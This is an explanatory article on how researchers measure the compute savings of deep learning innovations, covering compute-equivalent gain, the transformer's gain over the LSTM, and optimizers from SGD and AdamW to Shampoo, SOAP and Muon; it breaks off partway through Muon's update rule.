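# How Much Compute Individual Deep Learning Innovations Save

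## Measuring an innovation by the compute it saves

Deep learning trains networks of adjustable numbers to perform a task by showing them examples. Since 2012 researchers have changed almost every part of the procedure, from the layout of the networks to the algorithm that adjusts the numbers, and many of these changes let a network reach the same quality with less computation. Researchers often express the savings as a multiplier, where a 2× innovation reaches the old result with half the computation. Most published multipliers concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The multipliers vary widely in quality, mostly because experimenters set up their comparisons differently.

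### What pretraining consumes

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, uses billions or trillions of tokens. After each batch of text, an algorithm called the optimizer makes small changes to the model's parameters, its adjustable numbers, so that the correct tokens become a little more probable.

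Researchers track progress by the loss, which is the model's average prediction error on text held out from training, so lower is better. To calculate it, they take the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, flip the sign, and average over all the tokens. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 20. No model can predict text perfectly, so the loss has a floor, and the part above the floor is called the reducible loss.

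Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each block computes an update from this vector and adds it back, and the running total is called the residual stream. A block has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value for each token, compares the token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it, converts the match scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values using those weights. The MLP then works on each token separately. It expands the vector to a greater width, applies a simple nonlinear function (the activation function) and shrinks the vector back. Normalization steps keep the numbers from becoming too large or too small, and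 a positional encoding supplies the order of the tokens. After the last block, an output layer converts each vector into probabilities for the next token.

Researchers usually measure training compute in FLOPs, single floating-point arithmetic operations. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of studying how models improve with scale, counts about 2 FLOPs per parameter per token for the forward pass, which produces the prediction, and about 4 for the backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about C = 6ND FLOPs. For one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, that is 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs. This example uses 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. Researchers call that ratio Chinchilla-optimal, after a 2022 DeepMind model, and a run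 with four times as many tokens per parameter has a Chinchilla ratio of 4.

A fuller count for n blocks of width d is

C = 6D [ n(4d² + 2Sd + 3dh) + dV ].

Here 4d² covers the four weight matrices of attention (query, key, value and output), and 2Sd covers comparing and mixing the S tokens in a sequence. The 3dh term covers an MLP with three matrices and inner width h, and dV covers the output layer for a vocabulary of V tokens. The short formula leaves out the 2Sd term, which matters more as sequences get longer.

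### The compute-equivalent gain

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) to compare improvements that researchers had tested on different benchmarks. They applied it to techniques added after pretraining, such as web browsing. Multipliers for single innovations help show how much AI progress comes from better methods and how much comes from bigger computers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that this split affects how well a legal cap on the size of training runs would work.

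*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the definition of compute-equivalent gain (CEG) used here. For an old training method A and a new method A′, the CEG function f(C) is defined so that training with A′ on compute C/f(C) matches the performance of training with A on compute C. If the old method needs 10^21 FLOPs to reach some loss and the new one needs 10^20, then f(10^21) = 10. A CEG multiplier is the value of f at one chosen C. The gain is scale-invariant if f stays about the same at every C, in which case a single small experiment is enough to measure it. If f changes with C, the gain is scale-dependent, and a multiplier means little without its compute level.

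Even the compute level reported with a gain can mislead, because conventions differ. Davidson and colleagues start from the improved model's compute and calculate how much more the old method would need, so in the example they would report a gain of 10 at 10^20 FLOPs rather than at 10^21. This makes no difference for a scale-invariant gain. They also require both methods to train compute-optimally, since otherwise part of the measured gain comes only from correcting an inefficiently trained baseline (the model and recipe used for comparison).

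Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, represents each method as a rising curve on a plot of capability against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic axis. A scale-invariant innovation shifts the curve left by the same distance everywhere. A scale-dependent innovation changes the curve's slope, so the horizontal gap between the old and new curves widens or narrows as compute grows.

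### Two ways to find the gap

A more direct method is to compare how much compute two training runs need to reach the same target loss. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models for 50,000 steps and used the baseline's final loss as the target. They trained variants with one change each, recorded the step at which each variant first reached the target, and divided 50,000 by that step to get a compute multiplier. In their compact model of about 50 million parameters, adding layer normalization lowered the best loss by 2 percent, from 3.799 to 3.725. The multiplier was 1.84×, meaning the baseline used 84 percent more compute to reach the target.

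This method takes little compute because it needs only one run per variant, but it is fragile. For their larger model, Sanderson and colleagues report a lower best loss for sparse attention than for the baseline (3.418 against 3.542), but they give sparse attention a multiplier of 0.964. Under their rule, a variant that beats the target within 50,000 steps cannot have a multiplier below 1, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

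Crossing points in the middle of a run can also mislead. Towards the end of training, most recipes lower the learning rate, which sets how much the optimizer changes the parameters at each step, and the loss falls as they do. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times during this phase, and they recommend comparing only finished runs.

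The more compute-intensive method is to train a series of models of increasing size with each recipe, fit a curve to each series, and measure the horizontal distance between the curves. The usual curve is L(C) = E + A·C^(−α), where L is the loss, C the compute, E the floor, A a constant and α the scaling exponent. Chu, Pai and Ma (2026), in *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning*, used this method on NESTOR, a transformer variant in which each token uses only some of the attention weights. They trained NESTOR and two baselines at four sizes, fitted a curve to each, and drew a horizontal line from every NESTOR result to the baselines' curves. At the largest size, they estimated that an ordinary transformer would need 4.1 times as much compute to match NESTOR, and that a mixture-of-experts model, which already sends each token through only a few of many MLPs, would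 need 1.22 times as much. Both figures are projections from curves with three free constants, each fitted to only four points.

Fitted curves also show where a multiplier will go. Suppose that both methods share the same floor and that their reducible losses are A·C^(−a) for the old method and B·C^(−b) for the new one. Setting the two equal gives

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^(1 − a/b).

If the exponents are equal, the last factor disappears and the gain is constant, but if the new method has a steeper curve (b larger than a), the gain grows without limit as compute increases. Even small differences in the exponents matter over large increases in compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.089 for one with four components rolled back to older designs. They reasonably treat the two as nearly the same across the small models they tested, but taken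 literally, the difference would multiply the gain by 1.8 over a millionfold increase in compute.

If the fitted floors differ, the baseline may be unable to reach some losses with any amount of compute, and f is undefined at those losses. Gundlach and colleagues avoid this by using one floor, 1.9, for all their models, reasoning that the floor depends on the text and not on the architecture.

The two methods can give different results for the same pair of models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the modern transformer's gain over the rolled-back one at 1.33× from fitted curves and 2.7× from individual training runs. The fitted figure deserves more trust because it uses models of many sizes rather than the course of a single run.

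### From loss to compute

Experiments produce losses, and the multiplier comes out of a conversion that magnifies every difference. Take reducible loss proportional to C^(−0.093), as in the modern transformer above. To cut reducible loss by 2 percent with the old method, compute has to rise by a factor of

0.98^(−1/0.093) = 0.98^(−10.75) ≈ 1.24,

or 24 percent. An innovation that lowers reducible loss by 2 percent at equal compute is therefore worth about 1.24×. To earn a multiplier of 2× it must lower reducible loss by a little over 6 percent.

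With a smaller exponent, the same change in loss corresponds to a larger change in compute. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) use an exponent of 0.05, at which a 2 percent change in loss becomes a 40 percent change in compute. They use the linear approximation, 0.02/0.05; the exact power gives 50 percent. Exponents differ between studies, partly because the training text and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) differ. The 2022 Chinchilla study found 0.154. The table applies the exact power to all three values.

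| Cut in loss | Multiplier at exponent 0.154 | At 0.093 | At 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.07× | 1.11× | 1.22× |
| 2% | 1.14× | 1.24× | 1.50× |
| 5% | 1.40× | 1.74× | 2.79× |
| 10% | 1.98× | 3.10× | 8.2× |

The percentages in the columns refer to different quantities. The exponent of 0.05 applies to the total loss, including the floor, while 0.093 applies to the reducible loss, which is the part above the floor. If the floor is 1.9 and the total loss is 3.4, the reducible loss is 1.5, and 2 percent of that is 0.03, or less than 1 percent of the total.

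For a small difference in loss, ΔL, the relative change in compute is about ΔL / (α(L − E)). With an exponent α of 0.093, an error of 0.01 in the loss changes the compute estimate by about 3 percent when the reducible loss, L − E, is 3.4, about 7 percent when it is 1.5, and over 20 percent when it is 0.5, so the loss of better models must be measured more precisely.

An error of 0.01 in the loss is easy to make, because two runs of the same recipe end at slightly different losses if they start from different random seeds (the numbers that fix the initial parameters and the order of the data). *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation in final loss of 0.0027 over five seeds for a model of 50 million parameters trained on 6 billion tokens. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports 0.0082 for a model of 300 million parameters trained on only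 200 million tokens. At a reducible loss of 1.5, these deviations correspond to about 2 and 6 percent of compute. A comparison between two runs includes the noise of both, so its error is about 1.4 times as large.

Many studies nevertheless run each recipe once. *SPICE* (2026), a study of pretraining spread over many machines, uses a single seed per configuration, rounds losses to two decimals, and cites other recent work that does the same because repeated runs cost too much. A claimed gain of 1.05× or 1.1× from one pair of small runs may therefore be due to chance, while a gain of 2× is far too large for seed noise to explain.

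### Choices that change the answer

The choice of target loss matters whenever a gain depends on scale. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of network, the transformer's advantage was 7.9× at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29× at 2.5. Experimenters cannot always choose a low target, because every variant has to reach it. In their tests of single components, the same researchers had to use a total loss of 5.3, at which a model typically gives the correct token a probability of 1 in 200. Applying those results to useful models requires assuming that the gains do not change with scale.

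Tuning the baseline can affect the measured saving more than the innovation does. A training recipe has many hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate and batch size that are chosen before training, and researchers have more reason to tune their own method than the baseline. Wen and colleagues took a recipe from OpenAI's GPT-3 that several papers on new optimizers had used as their baseline, changed only the learning rate, and got a speedup of up to 2× on a model with 100 million parameters. A new optimizer that beat the untuned recipe by 2× might therefore have contributed nothing. Each method has to be tuned separately, rather than given the same settings, because the best settings differ between methods. For weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, Wen and colleagues found that the best value was about 0.6 for one optimizer and 0.1 for another.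 Even when both methods are well tuned, the multiplier depends on which baseline is used.

How a multiplier changes with model size depends on tuning. Wen and colleagues found that the advantage of the best new optimizers over the standard one, AdamW, shrank from 1.4× at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1× at 1.2 billion. Qiu and colleagues kept it near 1.4× from 0.19 billion to 1.4 billion parameters by adjusting the learning rate and weight decay to each model's width, but it vanished when they left those settings fixed. A multiplier that falls with size may therefore reflect either a real limit of the method or settings that no longer suit the larger model, and small experiments alone cannot determine which.

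The last choice is how to measure compute. Anyone can calculate FLOPs without reference to a particular machine, but *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022), a survey of efficient training methods, notes that they have no formal, universal definition. Chu and colleagues include the arithmetic of comparing tokens in attention, and by that count NESTOR uses no more compute than its baselines. Under the common shortcut of counting only the weight matrices, it uses 4 to 8 percent more. That difference is noticeable next to NESTOR's reported gain of 1.13× to 1.29× over the mixture-of-experts baseline.

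Counting tokens is simpler still, and it is fair as long as both methods do the same amount of computation per token. Wen and colleagues measure speedup as the number of tokens AdamW would need, read from a fitted curve, divided by the number the new optimizer used. They justify this by noting that a good implementation keeps the extra computation per step under 10 percent. That hardly matters for a gain of 1.4×, but an overhead close to 10 percent would cancel nearly all of a 1.1× gain.

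Wall-clock time, the elapsed time of a run on stated hardware, is closest to what a developer pays for. It also captures savings that FLOP counts miss, such as those of FlashAttention, a faster way of computing ordinary attention. Sanderson and colleagues scored FlashAttention at 1× in FLOPs, although it cut one training run from 484 minutes to 320. However, wall-clock results depend on the chips and software used, and a method that suits one generation of hardware may lose its advantage on the next. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) compares three kinds of transformer by parameters, FLOPs and throughput (the amount of data a model processes per second) and finds that a design can look good on one measure and poor on another. It recommends against relying on any single indicator, which matters most for designs that change the work per token, because the three units can then differ by more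 than the gain itself.

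## The change from recurrent networks to the transformer

In the mid-2010s, the leading language models were recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary of what they have read. Most used the long short-term memory (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer in 2017, at first for translation, and within a few years it had replaced the LSTM in almost every large language model. Estimates of how much compute the transformer saves range from about 7× to several hundred times. They differ largely because researchers compare the two networks at different amounts of compute.

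### How each network reads text

An LSTM keeps two vectors as it reads. The cell state c is its long-term memory, and the hidden state h is what it uses to predict the next token. At token t the network takes the token's vector and the previous hidden state, multiplies both by learned matrices, and produces four new vectors. One of them, g, holds candidate content for the memory. The other three are gates, whose entries lie between 0 and 1: the forget gate r sets how much of each memory entry survives, the input gate i sets how much of the candidate enters, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory appears in the hidden state. The update is

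c_t = r_t · c_(t−1) + i_t · g_t

h_t = o_t · tanh(c_t),

where the dots multiply the vectors entry by entry and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1.

Everything the model retains from earlier text has to pass through these two vectors. If the forget gate for an entry stays at 0.9, only half a percent of the original content is left after 50 tokens, compared with about 60 percent at 0.99. An LSTM can therefore carry information a long way, but it has to learn to keep the gates very close to 1 for the right entries, and it has to store the information before reading the later text that determines whether it is needed. Training is also harder over long distances. To use an error at one token to correct what the network stored much earlier, the training signal has to travel back through every step in between, and researchers usually cut it off after some dozens of tokens to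 save memory.

Self-attention removes the chain. Using the query, key and value vectors q, k and v, the output for token t is

z_t = Σ w_ts · v_s, with w_ts = exp(q_t·k_s / √m) / Σ exp(q_t·k_u / √m),

where both sums run over all tokens up to t and m is the length of the query and key vectors. The weight w_ts depends on how well the two tokens match and not on how far apart they are, so token 900 can draw on token 3 as directly as on token 899. (The positional encoding lets the model take distance into account where that helps.)

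The second difference is speed. An LSTM cannot compute h_t before it has h_(t−1), so a passage of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 consecutive steps. During training, the whole passage is available from the start, so a transformer can process all its positions together in a few large matrix multiplications per layer. The number of consecutive steps then depends on the number of layers, not the length of the passage. This suits graphics processors, which perform thousands of operations at once. However, the number of token comparisons in a transformer grows with the square of the passage length, while an LSTM's work grows in proportion to the length.

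Multipliers in FLOPs leave out this gain in speed, so they probably understate what the transformer was worth to the people who adopted it.

### Estimates from published systems

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, mainly studied image recognition, where they found that the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 network fell 44-fold in seven years. For English–French translation, they calculated that a 2017 transformer matched Seq2Seq, an LSTM system from 2014, with 61 times less compute. It matched GNMT, Google's 2016 LSTM system, with 9 times less compute.

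Both comparisons are between whole systems, so they include the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. GNMT already used a form of attention to look back at the source sentence, which may partly explain why the transformer's lead over it was smaller. The 9× figure is the better guide to what Google gained by dropping recurrence, although it covers only one task and one pair of systems.

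A broader estimate came from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered about 230 language models with known losses on three standard text collections. Of these, 103 were transformers and 127 were older designs, mostly recurrent. They then fitted one formula to all of them:

L = s · (A/N^α + B/D^β).

Here N and D are the model's parameters and training tokens, adjusted upward each year to represent general progress in methods. The factor s is 1 for the older designs and a single fitted value below 1 for transformers. In the first version of the study, transformers had a loss 4.6 percent lower than other models with the same resources, which Ho and colleagues converted into a gain of 7.2×, with a 95 percent interval from 3.3× to 45.7×. In the version for the NeurIPS conference, they raised the difference to 5.4 percent and the gain to 9.6×,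 with a 90 percent interval from 4.3× to 34.5×. On a logarithmic scale, 9.6× is 23 percent of the algorithmic progress they estimate for the nine years to 2023, or roughly two years' worth.

Later work sometimes credits this study with a much higher figure. Gundlach and colleagues cite it for a 60× gain from the LSTM to the transformer, but that number seems to be Hernandez and Brown's 61×, which Ho and colleagues quote as an example.

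The 5.4 percent cut in loss equals a 9.6× compute saving only if loss falls very slowly as compute grows, as a power law with an exponent of about 0.025. At an exponent of 0.05, which Qiu and colleagues used for total loss, the same cut would equal a saving of about 3×. The smaller exponent comes from models that differ in tokenizers, text preparation and evaluation, and Ho and colleagues describe their data as noisy.

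The formula also makes the gain almost independent of scale. Because one factor multiplies the whole expression, the estimate changes little with compute, from 8.4× at 10^22 FLOPs to 9.6× at 10^25. Ho and colleagues also tested versions in which the exponents could change over time, and these predicted held-out models about as well as the main version. This is weak evidence for a constant gain, because newer designs and larger training runs arrived together and their effects are hard to separate in the data. Epoch AI, where most of the team was based, warns in its summary of the work that the model cannot reliably estimate the effect of specific innovations.

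### Training both networks at many sizes

To separate the effect of design from that of scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network under the same conditions. They trained every model on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, with the GPT-2 tokenizer and sequences of 128 tokens. The transformers were 32 to 256 numbers wide, with depth increasing in proportion from 2 to 16 layers, and had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. One series used modern components, and another was the rolled-back transformer, which approximates the 2017 design. The LSTMs had a single layer and, in the revised version of the study, up to 20.5 million parameters. Their settings came mostly from a strong recipe that Melis and colleagues published in 2017, just before the transformer took over.

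The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They tried eight learning rates at each of 11 widths, in short runs that used 5 percent of the compute-optimal number of tokens. They fitted a parabola to the results at each width to find the best learning rate, then fitted a power law to predict the best rate at all other sizes. The main runs used 40 tokens per parameter, twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount, so that each model would train at least until its size was the most efficient choice. The researchers then took the lowest loss that any run reached at each amount of compute, starting at 10^16 FLOPs, and fitted a power law to those points.

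In a separate set of small experiments, the researchers took a transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older alternative. They tried at least three learning rates for each variant and compared the compute each needed to reach a loss of 5.3. All the changes they tested this way, including the switch from the LSTM, account for less than a 10× reduction in compute at that scale.

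The runs at many sizes gave these fits, with reducible loss measured above the shared floor of 1.9:

- LSTM: 39.7 · C^(−0.067)
- 2017-style transformer: 74.9 · C^(−0.089)
- modern transformer: 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

The transformer curves are clearly steeper than the LSTM's, so the gain grows with compute. Putting the fits for the LSTM and the modern transformer into the general formula for f(C) gives

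f(C) = (39.7/86.2)^(1/0.093) · C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28 / 4,170.

A transformer needs about 7 times less compute to match an LSTM trained with 10^16 FLOPs, and about 49 times less to match one trained with 10^19 FLOPs. This factor nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's training compute.

Those figures start from the LSTM's compute. Starting from the transformer's compute, as Davidson and colleagues would, gives much larger figures, because the LSTM improves more slowly as compute increases. The ratio grows as C^0.39.

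| Compute (FLOPs) | Gain if the LSTM uses this much | Gain if the transformer uses this much |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 7× | 15× |
| 10^17 | 14× | 37× |
| 10^18 | 26× | 91× |
| 10^19 | 49× | 223× |

The same two curves therefore support both "49×" and "223×" at 10^19 FLOPs. Sanderson and colleagues, who also class the transformer as an innovation whose value depends on compute, earlier estimated 20× to 50× near that level. Their estimate is consistent with the first column but not the second.

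Gundlach and colleagues report gains of 7.9× and 29× at reducible losses of 3.4 and 2.5, slightly above the 6.8× and 25× that these fits give. Rounding probably explains the difference, because an error of 0.0005 in an exponent shifts the compute estimate by tens of percent at this distance from the origin.

The 2017-style transformer already had most of the advantage. The same calculation gives about 7× for it at 10^16 FLOPs and 40× at 10^19, nearly as much as for the modern transformer. The steeper slope came with the change of architecture, though the later refinements that the study tested also improved the transformer.

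The researchers extended the curves to estimate the gain for larger models. They estimate a gain of about 77× at the compute typical of 2017. At the compute of leading models in 2023, they estimate a gain of 352× from replacing the LSTM with what they call the Kaplan transformer. The Kaplan transformer is the 2017-style design with its parameters and data balanced according to OpenAI's 2020 scaling advice, which turned out to call for too little data for large models.

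Because the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows with compute, measured progress depends on which of the two is the baseline. If developers invented nothing and trained the same transformer design with more compute every year, their compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM would still rise, by about 63 percent a year in Gundlach and colleagues' calculation. They would show no progress against a dense transformer (one that uses all its parameters for every token). Some of what looked like steady progress from new ideas after 2017 may therefore have been the transformer's lead widening as compute budgets grew.

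### How far the curves can be stretched

Within the tested range, the slopes differ by much more than the error of the fits, which is at most 0.001 in either exponent. The projections are much less certain, because the fits cover little more than one order of magnitude of compute and the models of 2023 used about five orders of magnitude more than the largest runs. By the 6ND rule, those runs used about 2 × 10^17 FLOPs for the transformer and 10^17 for the LSTM. Even the 29× figure probably involves some extrapolation, because the fitted LSTM curve reaches a reducible loss of 2.5 only at about 8 × 10^17 FLOPs, which is more than the largest LSTM run used.

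To test how much their estimate depends on the slopes, Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOPs fixed. Their total for all algorithmic progress up to 2023, which is 3,360× with the original gap, then ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they instead kept the coefficient of the power law fixed, the total ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×, but this also changes the losses in the range they had measured. Moving the floor between 1.6 and 2.2 had relatively little effect on the total.

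A 25 percent error in the gap is easier to make than it sounds, because it amounts to only 0.0065 in the LSTM's exponent. Over a tenfold range of compute, that changes the reducible loss at the upper end by 1.5 percent, or about 0.04. A better training recipe that lowered the loss of the largest LSTMs by 0.04 and left the smallest unchanged would reduce the total to around 500×.

Such a recipe may well exist. Researchers have spent years working out how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on doing the same for LSTMs. They also found that a single setting can matter a lot. The 2017 recipe used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to prevent it from memorising a small dataset. Dropout was harmful on a dataset as large as C4, and removing it lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM curve, the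 same improvement would otherwise take about 8× more compute, a factor as large as the transformer's entire advantage at the smallest scales. The researchers removed dropout for all their runs, so the published comparison already includes this correction, but there may be other corrections to make.

The small size of the models is a further problem. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a width of 384, the table of token vectors holds 19.3 million of the largest LSTM's 20.5 million parameters, and the recurrent part has only about 1.2 million. In the largest transformer, more than half the parameters are in the attention and MLP blocks. The LSTM curve thus describes models whose parameters are mostly token vectors, and it may not hold for networks whose parameters are mostly recurrent. Two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer LSTMs at every size tested, and their curve was flatter. But nobody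 would use a single very wide layer for an LSTM trained with 10^22 FLOPs, and these experiments cannot show how well a deeper one would do.

The short sequences have the opposite effect, because a passage of 128 tokens gives self-attention little opportunity to use distant information. Ho and colleagues note that tests with contexts of more than 1,000 tokens may favour the transformer more. The LSTM's training signal reached back only 32 tokens, which was normal for the period but limits what the network can learn even from 128.

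The first version of the study, from November 2025, estimated total progress from 2012 to 2023 at 6,930×, and the abstract by Gundlach and colleagues on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, still gives that figure. The later text revises it to 3,360×. This twofold change is small compared with the range in the sensitivity test, and the transformer is the largest single contributor in both versions. The figure of 352× is therefore best read as "probably in the hundreds", and it could be lower if someone finds a better way to scale LSTMs.

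### Recurrence after the LSTM

All these numbers come from comparing the transformer with the LSTM as it stood before 2018, so they do not establish that recurrence itself is inefficient. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with the xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM whose compute grows only linearly with the length of the text. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters and were trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens, a far larger scale than in the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues. The xLSTM consistently reached a lower loss than the transformer for the same compute.

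Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, co-wrote the study, and the team had more reason to tune its own design than to tune the transformer. Even so, if a recurrent network can match transformers at 7 billion parameters, the widening gap in the earlier experiments is specific to the old LSTM and its training recipe. Using the xLSTM as the point of comparison would put the transformer's gain at about 1× or slightly less.

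### Whether architecture changes the exponent

Before these experiments, many researchers expected a new architecture to shift the scaling curve without changing its slope. Several theories derive the scaling exponent from the structure of the training data, which implies that every reasonable network should end up with the same exponent. If these theories are right, the LSTM's curve should eventually run parallel to the transformer's, and the transformer's gain would level off instead of growing without limit.

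Gundlach and colleagues cite two experimental studies in support of this view. Hestness and colleagues (2017) found the same exponent for LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, and for two different optimizers. Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little difference among several transformer layouts and transformer-LSTM hybrids. Neither result contradicts the measured gap very directly, because the first study compares one recurrent design with another and the hybrids in the second still contained a good deal of attention. Both studies also measured how loss falls with more data, which is not quite the same as how it falls with compute when model size grows too.

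Droppo and Elibol (2021) compared LSTMs and transformers on speech recordings and found a steeper scaling curve for the transformer. Their result is the closest precedent for the one on text. They also found that LSTMs can be more efficient at small sizes, as expected if the transformer's steeper curve crosses the LSTM's. The fits on C4 also imply a crossing, near 10^13 FLOPs, which is far less compute than Gundlach and colleagues used for any of their models. Ho and colleagues cite both Droppo and Elibol and Tay and colleagues (2022), who also report that different architectures scale differently.

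The direct comparisons thus suggest that the old LSTM and the transformer really do differ in slope, at least over the range that researchers have tested. Researchers don't yet know whether the difference lasts through another five orders of magnitude. Finding out would be expensive, because it would require training very large LSTMs that have no other use.

J. Tillman, writing for Forethought in August 2026, accepts the evidence and considers what it implies for the pace of progress. Using the first version's figures, Tillman compares the 21,400× gain from 2017 to 2025 under actual, rising budgets with a gain of only 155× over the same years at a constant 10^18 FLOPs. At constant compute, methods take about 13 months to double in efficiency instead of about 7, and almost all of that slower progress comes from the transformer. Tillman also argues that rising budgets would have made the transformer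 hard to miss, because by 2026 even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by roughly 100×. These conclusions rest on the same fitted curves, so they share the uncertainty about the slope. The figure for 10^18 FLOPs is much less affected, since it lies only about one order of magnitude beyond the measured runs.

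## Optimizers from SGD and Adam to Muon

A better optimizer saves training compute without changing the size or speed of the finished model. AdamW has been the standard optimizer for language models for most of the past decade. Researchers have proposed many replacements since 2023, usually claiming savings of 1.4× to 2×. Independent estimates for the best of them range from 1.1× to more than 2×, depending on how the experimenters chose the learning rate, batch size and model.

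### SGD and AdamW

The backward pass produces a gradient g, which holds one number per parameter: the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter increased. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves every parameter a small step in the opposite direction. Each batch is only a sample of the training text, so its gradient is noisy. Most users of SGD smooth out the noise with momentum, a decaying sum of past gradients:

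m_t = β · m_(t−1) + g_t

w_t = w_(t−1) − η · m_t

Here w stands for the parameters, η for the learning rate, and β for a number such as 0.9 that sets how slowly old gradients fade. The same learning rate applies to all the parameters, although their gradients differ greatly in size. A learning rate low enough for the parameters with large gradients barely changes those with small gradients.

Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, in effect gives each parameter its own step size. AdamW is a later version by Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter that keeps weight decay separate from the gradient. Each step has four parts:

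1. m_t = β₁ · m_(t−1) + (1 − β₁) · g_t
2. v_t = β₂ · v_(t−1) + (1 − β₂) · g_t²
3. m̂_t = m_t / (1 − β₁^t) and v̂_t = v_t / (1 − β₂^t)
4. w_t = w_(t−1) − η · m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε) − η · λ · w_(t−1)

The first line averages recent gradients, the second averages their squares, and the third corrects both averages for having started at zero. The last line divides the average gradient by the gradient's typical size and applies weight decay of strength λ. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. A parameter whose gradient stays the same moves by η at every step, whether that gradient is large or small. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the parameter moves less, because positive and negative gradients cancel in m but their squares still add up in v.

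Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 1.67× for AdamW over SGD and found no clear change in the scaling exponent, so the gain seems to be scale-invariant. But it depends on batch size. In *Is Your Batch Size the Problem?* (2025), Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto nearly closed the gap by training SGD with small batches and high momentum. Developers of large models can rarely do this, because they need large batches to use thousands of chips efficiently. For them, the gain from AdamW may be larger than a comparison at small batches indicates.

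### Scalar and matrix preconditioning

Preconditioning is how an optimizer transforms the gradient before taking a step. AdamW uses scalar preconditioning, which multiplies each entry of the gradient by a separate number. But most of a transformer's parameters belong to matrices, whose entries act together. Matrix preconditioning multiplies the whole gradient matrix by other matrices, so it can account for relations between rows and columns.

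The singular value decomposition, G = UΣVᵀ, shows the difference. It splits a matrix G into separate directions, each linking one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs, and the singular values in Σ give their strengths. For example, the gradient matrix with rows (11, 9) and (9, 11) has a strong direction with singular value 20 and a weak one with singular value 2. If this gradient arrived at every step, AdamW would reduce each entry to its sign, giving an update matrix of ones. The singular values of that matrix are 2 and 0, so the weak direction would disappear. A matrix preconditioner can instead produce an update with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose singular values are both 1, so training advances equally along the two directions.

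Shampoo, which Gupta, Koren and Singer published in 2018, keeps running averages of how the rows and the columns of the gradient correlate:

L_t = β · L_(t−1) + (1 − β) · G_t G_tᵀ

R_t = β · R_(t−1) + (1 − β) · G_tᵀ G_t

W_t = W_(t−1) − η · L_t^(−1/4) · G_t · R_t^(−1/4)

Without the averaging, L^(−1/4) equals UΣ^(−1/2)Uᵀ and R^(−1/4) equals VΣ^(−1/2)Vᵀ. The powers of Σ then cancel and the update becomes UVᵀ, in which every singular value is 1. Qiu and colleagues note that later researchers got better results with an exponent of −1/2. They also write that Shampoo's main weakness is that inverting L and R takes compute that grows with the cube of the layer's width, and can be unstable. Two common remedies are blocking, which cuts each matrix into smaller pieces, and grafting, which takes the direction of the step from Shampoo and its length from Adam.

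SOAP, by Vyas and colleagues, runs Adam in a rotated set of coordinates:

1. Update L and R as in Shampoo.
2. Find their eigenvectors, Q_L and Q_R, which are the directions in which the rows and the columns vary independently.
3. Rotate the gradient: G′ = Q_Lᵀ G Q_R.
4. Apply Adam's averages and division to G′, giving N.
5. Rotate back and take the step: W_t = W_(t−1) − η · Q_L N Q_Rᵀ, plus any weight decay.

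The entries of G′ are nearly uncorrelated, so Adam loses less by treating them separately. But SOAP uses more memory than AdamW. For a square matrix, SOAP stores six matrices of the same size (two averages, L, R and two sets of eigenvectors), while AdamW stores two.

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues developed in 2024 to set a speedrun record, is simpler:

1. M_t = β · M_(t−1) + G_t
2. O_t = NewtonSchulz(M_t), which approximates UVᵀ for the matrix M_t
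3. W_t = W_(t−1) − η · (s · O_t + λ · W_(t−1))

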